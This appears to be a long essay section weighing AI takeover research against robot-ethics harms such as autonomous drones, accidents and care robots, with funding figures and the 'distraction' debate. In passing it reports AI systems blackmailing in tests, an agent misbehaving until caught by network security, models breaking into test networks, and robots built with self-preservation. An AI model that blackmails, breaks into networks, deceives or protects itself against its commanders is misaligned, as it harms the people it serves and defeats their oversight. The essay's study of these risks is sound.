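Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, improving its systems and serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. This removes 44% or 32% of the risk, thousands of times the share removed in Jones's baseline. Part of this gap is reasonable, because Gan's company redirects the computers on which the dangerous systems run, when it matters most. But Gan also has to assume how quickly safety research produces knowledge and how much that knowledge helps.

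Experiments give better numbers, but on a narrower question. Training on documents and stories made blackmail much rarer in Anthropic's test, but no one knows how to convert a lower blackmail rate into a lower probability of takeover.

### Tiny probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Even a correct expected-value calculation can seem to give absurd advice. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later turned into a dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises him a fantastic reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

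Patrick Lin raised a similar worry in 2017, using one in a hundred million as his example of a tiny probability. In the worked example, a risk that small would justify spending at most $34 million if research removed all of it, and at most $340,000 if research removed a hundredth of it. A $10 billion programme would therefore not be justified at Lin's odds, which is the result he would want.

This calculation becomes a problem when V has no sensible limit. If V includes 10 quadrillion future lives, a figure Bostrom has used, then cutting Lin's one-in-a-hundred-million risk by 1% is worth $10 trillion. Anyone who finds that absurd has a good reason to leave such numbers out of public budgets, but the case for takeover research doesn't depend on them.

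A programme that removes a hundredth of a 1% takeover risk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone's life. That chance has value, although critics also complain that the money will almost certainly make no difference. Road safety measures make no difference to nearly all the drivers they cover either, but officials can count road deaths afterwards to see whether a measure worked. If no takeover happens, nobody will be able to tell from that whether the research helped. This is a good reason to demand intermediate evidence from researchers, such as defences that work in tests.

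### Invented numbers

The break-even method partly answers another objection, that p and r are guesses and multiplying them only makes them look scientific. Nobody has to know whether the risk is 1% or 4% if the programme is worth its cost at any risk above 0.03%. Refusing to calculate doesn't avoid guessing either, because Lin's judgement that takeover didn't justify "much effort" already assumed that the benefit was small compared with the cost.

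But the break-even figure is only as reliable as the guess about r, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose r to produce it. The example also assumes that research can only help, which may not have been true of research on learning from human feedback. If a programme has a 60% chance of removing a hundredth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount, the expected reduction is a five-hundredth of the risk, and the expected benefit falls from $340 billion to $68 billion, or to zero if the odds are even. The choice of projects therefore matters as much as the size of the budget.

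### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has published several criticisms of existential-risk arithmetic. One concerns people who think extinction is both very likely and overwhelmingly important to prevent. Suppose that each century of human history has value v and that extinction has the same probability q in every century. The expected value of the future is then

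v(1 − q) / q.

If q is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If q is 1%, the same change raises it from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because when the risk is higher, the future to be saved is shorter. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about the risk makes preventing it look less astronomically valuable than many longtermists suppose.

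Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay the same. If humanity faces a 20% risk this century and only 0.01% in each later one, removing the present risk is worth about 2,000 centuries. This argument depends heavily on the idea that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous time, and Thorstad finds little support for that idea.

He also criticises calculations that treat a small cut in one century's risk as a cut in the risk over all future time, and those that assume an enormous future population. Even at a risk of 1% per century, humanity has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, so anyone who claims to have secured a future that long must explain how the risk stays low throughout.

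These are serious problems for estimates that depend on trillions of future people. They have little effect on the worked example, which counts only Americans alive today. Thorstad's other work is more relevant to the example, because he doubts the argument that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves into superintelligence. If he is right, p is lower than many AI researchers think.

### Rival uses of the money

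A programme can pass a government's test and still be a poor use of money. In the worked example, $10 billion reduces the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for 340 million people. That saves an expected 34,000 lives at about $290,000 each, far less than the $14.2 million American transport officials are willing to spend per life saved. But the best health charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000.

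The comparison understates the benefit of the research because a takeover would also kill people outside the United States. Counting deaths worldwide lowers the cost to about $12,000 per life, which is still more than twice the charities' figure. To match the charities, the programme would have to remove about a fortieth of a 1% risk, though a smaller reduction would be enough for a donor who also gives weight to future generations.

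Such charities can now use a lot of money. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the charity evaluator committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. A donor who thinks r is tiny would do better to give to these charities. The evidence for their effects is also much stronger, and some donors will prefer a smaller, certain benefit for that reason alone.

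Swoboda and colleagues set out another argument for spending the money elsewhere. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, meaning people's own errors and weaknesses. Reducing that frailty would therefore reduce the risk, and there are other good reasons to do so, so takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. Swoboda and colleagues consider the last step open to debate.

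General precautions help. Ordinary network security, for example, caught the AI Security Institute's misbehaving agent. But careful people also need working tools, because Anthropic couldn't have found out where the faults in Claude Mythos 5 came from through better habits alone.

### What AI safety research gets

When Lin was writing, hardly anyone funded work on takeover. The largest funder of AI safety is now Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. One grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

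The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main philanthropic funders, lists giving that totals about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. The totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another. They also leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety research.

The number of researchers has grown more slowly. By a rough count, 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of those working in 2025 did technical research. Academic interest is broader. At two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, about 8% of accepted papers concerned AI safety, up from 0.3% at three such conferences in 2019.

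Little of this is research specifically on takeover. Of 2,328 safety papers at these conferences from 2019 to 2026, 34 were mainly about scheming and deception and 9 about control, meaning ways to keep a system safe even if it works against its overseers. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Interpretability may well help against takeover, but it has other uses. The funding isn't specific to takeover either. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million in the 2026 total comes from a programme that also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

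AI ethics has no comparable total, partly because universities, civil rights groups and companies' legal departments pay for much of the work under other names. In October 2025, ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, an initiative on AI's effects on jobs, education, democracy and culture. That averages $100 million a year, much less than Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety, but it is only one part of the funding for AI ethics.

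Both amounts are tiny beside the cost of building AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. That is about 700 times what the philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in the same year. The AI industry could easily afford a much larger safety programme, but the ratio is a poor guide to how large it should be, since a data centre is expensive whether or not it is dangerous.

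More money may be coming. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion. Neither sum is reserved for safety, and Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders also say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

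Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices.

### Any effort, or more effort

The worked example makes a good case for spending the first $10 million on research, but the same argument doesn't justify adding another billion dollars to a budget that already exceeds one billion. The first researchers can choose the most promising problems, and later funding has to go to whatever remains.

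Suppose, following Cotton-Barratt's assumption about problems of unknown difficulty, that each doubling of annual spending removes the same further share of the risk, k. Going from $550 million to $1.1 billion then removes as much as going from $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion, but costs less than a third as much. An extra dollar is worth spending as long as the annual budget is below

V × p × k / 0.69,

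where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With the worked example's stakes and a 1% risk, the limit is about $49 billion a year if a doubling removes a thousandth of the risk. If a doubling removes only a hundred-thousandth, the limit is about $490 million, which philanthropic funders passed in 2025. Two people who agree on the stakes and the risk could therefore agree that the subject deserved money in 2010 and disagree about whether it needs more now.

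The growth in funding has also shifted the shortage from money to people. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It is hiring, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because philanthropic funding may have more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, and experienced researchers take years to train. Coefficient Giving also argues that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Until more people are available, donors may achieve more by paying to train researchers than by giving more to projects that can't fill their posts.

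## Compare with the nearer-term problems of robot ethics

Most people who could research takeover could study the harms of existing robots instead. Lin gave those harms priority in 2010, and we can now check his worries about them, too, against sixteen years of events.

In *Robot Ethics*, a 2011 blog post, Lin introduced a survey of the field that he wrote with Abney and Bekey, his co-authors on the Navy report. They grouped the issues into safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. Accidents and hacking mainly concern safety, while responsibility and privacy mainly concern law, and companionship and jobs are social issues. Autonomous weapons raise problems in all three groups.

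Surveys of robot ethics usually left out takeover. In *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots*, Łichocki, Kahn and Billard (2011) chose not to discuss robots "capable of annihilating mankind" and referred readers to other authors. The list of nearer-term problems has since grown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* also covers manipulation, opacity and bias, which arise from software whether or not a robot is involved.

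### Telling soldiers from civilians

The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, so attackers must tell civilians from combatants. In 2008 Lin and colleagues reported that some experts thought this too hard for a machine, particularly where insurgents pose as civilians. A robot would also have to recognise soldiers who were wounded or had surrendered. It might meet a girl running towards it after a ball in a building that terrorists use, or a child pointing an ice cream cone at it.

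They answered that soldiers make the same mistakes. A frightened soldier might shoot the girl, whereas a robot feels no fear, and they suggested that a robot no worse than a soldier might be good enough for now. They also discussed two ways to make the task easier. Robots could aim only at weapons, not at the people holding them, or fight only in areas of heavy combat that civilians had presumably left. Neither is reliable, because a robot that mistakes a cone for a gun can't aim only at guns, and some civilians are too old or ill to leave.

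A commander must also weigh the civilian deaths an attack may cause against its military value, so recognising people correctly wouldn't be enough. The rules don't give numbers for this. Lin and colleagues ask whether an army may kill one high-ranking combatant if doing so also kills five civilians. A programmer may have to answer that question before it comes up, which an officer doesn't have to do.

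The war in Ukraine has since brought autonomy to cheap drones. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes software that lets a drone lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres by itself. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies report, which found that such guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. One company's guidance module costs $50 to $100.

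A drone of this kind isn't strictly an autonomous weapon if a person has chosen its target. The hit rate measures only whether the drone reaches the chosen object, which may not be a lawful target. Better aim could spare bystanders some stray explosions, but cheaper attacks could also become more frequent.

Reports of drones that choose their own targets are rarer and harder to confirm. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, after operators switched them to "Terminator mode".

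The best-documented case dates from 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused with no human in the loop.

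CNN Brasil adds that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments. The deaths therefore look more like the result of an accident with an explosive drone that somebody had decided to test in a city than of a failure to tell civilians from soldiers.

The known harm from fully autonomous weapons is still small. The UN's human rights monitors attributed about 580 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025 to short-range drones, but people steered most of those drones. Armies don't publish error rates for target recognition in combat, so outsiders can't tell whether autonomous weapons meet even the modest standard of 2008.

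### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Better target recognition would not satisfy Robert Sparrow, whose objection the 2008 report tried to answer. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system may have worked out that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks who should stand trial, and argues roughly as follows:

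1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold somebody responsible for the people it kills.
2. Holding the programmers responsible is unfair if they warned of the system's limits, or if it learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. Holding the commander responsible is unfair if the machine really chose its own target.
4. Holding the machine responsible makes no sense, because nobody can punish it.
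5. So it is unethical to use such a weapon in war.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same rule might work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks a machine that makes its own decisions is different. But an officer who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can foresee its choices has also made a decision, possibly a reckless one. A senior officer could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow would probably reply that this would punish people for decisions they didn't make.

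Besides proposing an obedient "slave morality", Lin and colleagues looked to existing law for ways to assign responsibility. A manufacturer is liable if it fails to warn of a known danger or to take proper care. Courts can divide responsibility, for instance 10% to one party and 90% to another. Under the law of agency, an athlete is bound by a contract her agent signs, and whoever authorises a robot to act could similarly answer for what it does. An army could also declare the commanding officer responsible, though Lin and colleagues thought this too simple where poor testing had let a fault through.

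These rules work well for deciding who pays the victims' families. But Sparrow asks who is guilty of a war crime, which money doesn't settle, and Lin and colleagues concede that punishing a robot is harder than punishing a company. A fine hurts a company because the company exists to make money, but it isn't clear what would hurt a robot.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) accept the just war theory Sparrow relies on but reject his conclusion. They argue that using killer robots is morally permissible and deny that responsibility is the crucial question.

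Sparrow's problem is mostly hypothetical for the weapons of 2026. Whoever sent an experimental drone to Zaporizhzhia can be held responsible for sending it. The problem is more immediate for systems that learn. Anthropic couldn't trace the recklessness of its Claude models to a cause, and a court deciding whether the company had been negligent would have no better evidence than the company had.

Sparrow also thought that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the dilemma for a while. He predicted that armies would come under pressure to drop the requirement, because battles were getting faster and enemies would attack the radio link between weapon and operator. That prediction has held up well. In Ukraine, a major attraction of autonomous guidance is that the drone no longer needs a stable radio link.

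### The UN talks of 2026

In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which they said "are not part of a distant future" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

On 21 November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that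 existing law already covers the weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it.

The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also quotes critics, including Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said that states were content to keep talking "for the 14th year". Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 call for a pause, so the campaigns against killer robots and against takeover share at least one leader.

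Diplomats already have a detailed draft. The ICRC's approach, described in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), has wide support. It would ban weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and would limit the targets, location, duration and scale of use of other autonomous weapons. These proposals resemble the 2008 ideas of aiming only at weapons and fighting only in set zones.

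The same paper argues that new technology has not produced better outcomes for civilians, and that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". It is an advocacy paper that gives no figures and doesn't separate damage by autonomous weapons from damage by ordinary bombs. Its argument from precedent is better. States banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely, which shows that governments can act against a weapon early.

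Anyone persuaded by the blinding-laser precedent should hesitate to dismiss work on takeover merely because no takeover has happened. The precedent is limited, though, because negotiators could describe a blinding laser precisely, whereas nobody can yet say which AI systems would be capable of a takeover.

### Weapons work and takeover

Some of this work would also make a takeover harder. Firm limits on the force delegated to machines would prevent a handover like the one that gives Skynet its missiles. Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate would contain the damage if a misaligned system were running it. Clear responsibility also helps, because an officer or manufacturer who expects to answer for a machine's actions has a reason to test it properly and keep a way of stopping it.

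The technical problems overlap too. A targeting system with the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 would keep finding reasons to treat the people in front of it as combatants. A training method that made models stop when uncertain would help prevent both this and a robot takeover.

Lin and colleagues describe another shared problem, self-defence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that military robots could hold their fire longer than soldiers because engineers need not give them an instinct for self-preservation. But such a robot may cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and an enemy who captures one intact can study or reprogram it, so an army has good reasons to let it protect itself. People who fear takeover expect self-preservation to emerge as a by-product of other goals, but here engineers might build it in deliberately. Research on how a robot could resist an enemy without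 resisting its own commanders would serve both fields.

The overlap is limited. None of the AI incidents of 2026 described earlier involved a weapon, and a treaty on drones wouldn't stop a model from breaking into a company's network. Much of the remaining work on weapons is diplomatic, and persuading Russia to accept a protocol wouldn't help researchers detect misalignment.

### Accidents and liability

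In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned during a South African army exercise, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Lin and colleagues thought it naive to expect no more such accidents. There have been more, but the rates in civilian life are fairly low.

Industrial robots have the longest record of harm. A robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, in 1979. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year out of around 5,000 fatal work injuries annually. Many of the victims were maintaining the robot when it moved. Fences, sensors and rules for cutting the power before repairs are effective protections, though dull subjects for research.

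Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed reports on surgical robots sent to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. They found 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries among more than 1.7 million operations, or about 8 deaths per 100,000. A report doesn't prove that the robot was at fault, since patients also die in operations without robots. Hospitals may also leave some accidents unreported, and the figures are old. Surgeons now use one manufacturer's robots in more than 2.5 million operations a year, so even a low death rate can mean many deaths.

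Self-driving cars have a better record than many people expected. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, mostly from the robotaxi company Waymo, compared the crash record of Waymo's driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. Waymo has an interest in the result, though the underlying crash reports are public. The distance was also too short to compare death rates, because American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance.

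If self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, delaying them could lead to more deaths than they cause. Crashes involving human drivers account for almost all of the about 1.2 million traffic deaths worldwide each year. Much of the benefit of safety research here may come from giving regulators enough evidence to approve safer cars sooner.

Courts have begun to divide blame much as Lin and colleagues expected. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software kept changing its classification of her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and the driver two-thirds responsible. It ordered Tesla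 to pay about $243 million. Sparrow feared that nobody would be responsible, but in the Uber case criminal blame fell on the least powerful person involved, which is a different kind of injustice.

Accident research reduces the risk of takeover mainly through practices that AI developers could copy: reporting failures, collecting near misses and testing machines before wide use. The emergency stop button, its best-known device, is less useful. It works on a factory arm because the arm doesn't represent the button or plan around it. The off-switch problem arises for systems that do, so a century of good practice with stop buttons gives little assurance about them.

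Work on lost connections is closer to the takeover problem. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost contact with its operators and flew about 23 miles, into the restricted airspace around Washington, before they regained control. Engineers have to decide in advance what a machine should do when nobody can reach it. They have to make the same decision for AI agents that work for hours without supervision.

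### Robots as carers and companions

Lin and colleagues asked whether people who leave elder care to robots are "pawning off" their obligations on machines that can't return affection. In 2010 Lin also worried about robot babysitters. Neither use has become common, so the harm so far is probably small, though nobody has measured it well.

Research can answer some of these questions. In a trial that Wendy Moyle and colleagues published in 2017, 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes received a robotic seal called Paro, the same seal with its robotics disabled, or ordinary care. Residents engaged somewhat more with the working seal than with the disabled one. The working seal also reduced agitation and increased pleasure more than ordinary care did, but the effects were modest, and a plush toy costs far less. The anthropologist James Wright, who studied robots in a Japanese care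 home, found a more mundane problem than neglect, which was that staff had extra work moving, cleaning and supervising the machines.

For children, the pressing cases now involve toys that contain language models. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had talked to the group's testers about sexual topics and where to find knives. The maker suspended sales. Regulators and parents can act on a finding like this within days, but it will take much longer to establish how years with such a toy affect a child.

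This work would do little to prevent a takeover. It might show how easily people become attached to machines, which matters if an AI system needs human helpers. But a rule against unsuitable conversation in talking teddy bears would not affect a system that recruits adults with money or threats.

### Privacy and the security of home robots

The 2008 report predicted that military robots would turn into civilian ones that guard buildings and control crowds, and that networks of them would make illegal surveillance easier. Most home robots are vacuum cleaners, and some have cameras. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that intimate pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media after the manufacturer sent them to contractors for labelling. The testers had agreed to share data, but probably not to having these pictures posted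 online. Hackers have also taken control of home robots that their makers had not secured properly.

No good count of such cases exists. Lawmakers have responded fairly quickly by the standards of weapons treaties. In 2024 the European Union adopted a law that will require makers of connected products, including robots, to design them securely and fix flaws after sale.

Privacy rules have almost no bearing on takeover. Security is a partial exception, because protecting a device against burglars also helps protect it against an AI system. But an AI system that controlled every vacuum cleaner in Europe could annoy people and spy on them without coming close to having power over humanity.

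### Jobs and dependence on machines

The best evidence on how industrial robots affect jobs comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020), who compared American regions that adopted robots at different speeds. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) found no significant fall in total employment across 17 countries, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. Robots have therefore hurt some places and groups without causing general unemployment. People now worry more about software that does office work.

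Policies for displaced workers, such as retraining or insurance, would be worth having whether or not a takeover is possible, but they wouldn't make one less likely. Dependence on robots may connect the two problems. Lin and colleagues considered the fear that surgeons would forget how to operate once robots did it for them, and didn't find it convincing. They noted that people still do arithmetic despite having calculators, and saw no reason to expect an art like heart surgery to disappear.

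Later evidence from four Polish clinics is less comforting. The clinics had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors working without the AI found at least one growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics adopted it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But if skills decay this way in power stations and banks, people will find it harder to switch AI systems off and do the work themselves. Keeping people in practice is therefore one of the few social measures that would also help against a takeover.

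### Why these problems might come first

People who put nearer problems first have reasons besides timing. Robots have already killed people, including Tetiana Bubynets and Elaine Herzberg, so nobody has to estimate the probability that one will. Many people also feel that a society owes more to actual victims of its machines than to possible victims of machines that may never exist.

Researchers also learn faster from harms that occur. Moyle could compare a working seal with a disabled one, and Waymo can check crash reports to see whether a change to its cars helped. A bad idea about a robotic arm may fail within months, while one about superintelligence can attract followers for decades. When the research succeeds, a manufacturer, a hospital or someone else can usually use it. That benefit doesn't depend on a forecast and would remain even if takeover turned out to be impossible.

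This work may also produce institutions that can deal with future dangers. A country with experienced accident investigators, and courts that know how to examine software, would be better prepared for a serious AI failure than one with only research papers on the subject. Lin preferred roughly this approach, taking one link of the chain at a time, and events since 2010 partly support him. He considered military robots the most urgent problem, and armies did move towards machines that make life-and-death decisions.

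### What another researcher would add

Even when a harm is certain, how much of it one more person can prevent still depends on how many people already work on the problem and on what is holding back a solution.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and have a detailed draft. Ninety-eight states may be willing to negotiate, and the obstacle is a few military powers that don't want restrictions. Another philosopher writing about responsibility would probably change little, but an expert who can verify whether a drone meets a rule, or a diplomat who can find wording that the United States accepts, might change a great deal.

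Makers of self-driving cars lose money when their cars crash, so they already pay large teams to prevent crashes. A donor would add little to those teams, though independent auditors would still be worth funding. Outside money would be better spent on research into companion robots and military robots. Companies have a weaker reason to study whether a companion robot harms a lonely customer who keeps paying for it, and armies have little reason to publish errors that kill foreign civilians.

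A rough calculation shows how the comparison with takeover works. Suppose autonomous weapons come to kill 1,000 civilians a year, far more than anyone has documented, that 1,000 people work on the problem, and that doubling their number would prevent a tenth of the deaths. If each doubling has the same effect, one extra person prevents about

1,000 × 0.1 / (0.69 × 1,000) ≈ 0.14

deaths a year, or one every seven years. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a takeover kills all 8 billion people at some point in the next century. That is an average of 800,000 expected deaths a year. With the 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025, an extra person prevents as many expected deaths as the weapons researcher if a doubling of effort removes only about 0.014% of the risk.

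This share is small, but that doesn't make takeover the clear priority, even for someone who accepts the 1%, because nobody knows whether the true figure for takeover is above or below 0.014%. Researchers could check the weapons figure of a tenth against casualty records after a few years. The calculation also puts a likely death and a remote chance of many deaths on the same scale, which people who care most about identifiable victims will reject. Still, it shows that a sceptic can't settle the matter only by pointing out that "these harms are happening now", and must also argue that the chance of takeover is far below 1% or that research on it achieves almost nothing.

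The argument from feedback has also weakened, because takeover researchers now have working models to test. Experiments like the blackmail test are poor substitutes for data from an actual takeover, but researchers can use them to find out that a safeguard has failed. The difference in feedback between the two fields is now one of degree.

The problems that the two fields share are a good choice for someone who can't decide between them: how to stop a machine that has lost contact with its operators, how to get it to hold back when evidence is ambiguous, how much force to delegate to it, and who answers for the result. This work is useful even if no takeover is possible, but it doesn't replace the rest of either field. It wouldn't have protected the people photographed by their vacuum cleaners, and getting a drone to return reliably to base when its radio fails doesn't address the hardest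 part of the takeover problem, which is a machine that plans to deceive people.

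## Check whether attention to takeover crowds out present harms

Many critics of takeover research argue that attention to AI catastrophe takes attention or money away from the harms AI does today. If this distraction argument is right, takeover research makes things worse for people harmed by existing systems. Ranking takeover against nearer problems would overlook this effect, because it assumes that work on one doesn't affect the other.

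### The argument at full strength

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that attention to takeover crowds out present harms. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. These harms were already occurring in the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless. They want policy to draw on research that outsiders can check, including social science, and they distrust papers from corporate laboratories that keep their data secret.

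Part of the essay is out of date. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls that can't reason, and such models have since broken into well-defended test networks without help. But the harms they list don't depend on the models being unable to reason, and better models could make some of those harms worse.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), from the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, explains why companies might encourage the distraction. Kayser-Bril recalls that tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a new method: warning of a future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies that make the systems can control them. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers.

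In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives. They also argue that companies have a financial motive for warning about superintelligence, because such warnings don't threaten their current business. Either the AI stays under control and profits continue, or everyone is dead and profits no longer matter.

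Together, these claims make a stronger argument than any of them does alone:

1. Legislators, regulators, journalists and donors have limited time and money.
2. AI companies have unusual influence over what these people discuss.
3. Companies would rather discuss future systems, because rules for those cost them little today.
4. So attention to takeover produces laws about systems that don't exist and leaves weak rules for those that do.

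Nobody has to be lying for this to work. A sincere warning uses up as much of a committee's afternoon as a cynical one.

### Four supposed effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has them, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, and that is a reason to check their evidence carefully, though it doesn't show they are wrong.

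| Supposed effect | Assessment by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They do this in many industries because they already have power, and academics and civil society groups also signed the 2023 extinction statement |
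| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence of it, and Google took its image generator offline over biased and historically inaccurate pictures |
| Politicians legislate for future systems | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger of a technology can draw attention to its other dangers. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that there may be some trade-offs.

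Their answer about hype is convincing, since ChatGPT came out before the wave of warnings. Their answer about executives is weaker. They observe that tobacco and energy companies usually minimised risks, but Kayser-Bril agrees and says AI companies behave differently. If executives use their influence to change the subject, it matters little whether they gained it by warning of extinction or already had it. Google's response to one embarrassing product doesn't show what its lobbyists talk about.

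### Experiments on public concern

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone.

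Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with no headlines. The third experiment, the largest, repeated questions from the first two.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
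| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
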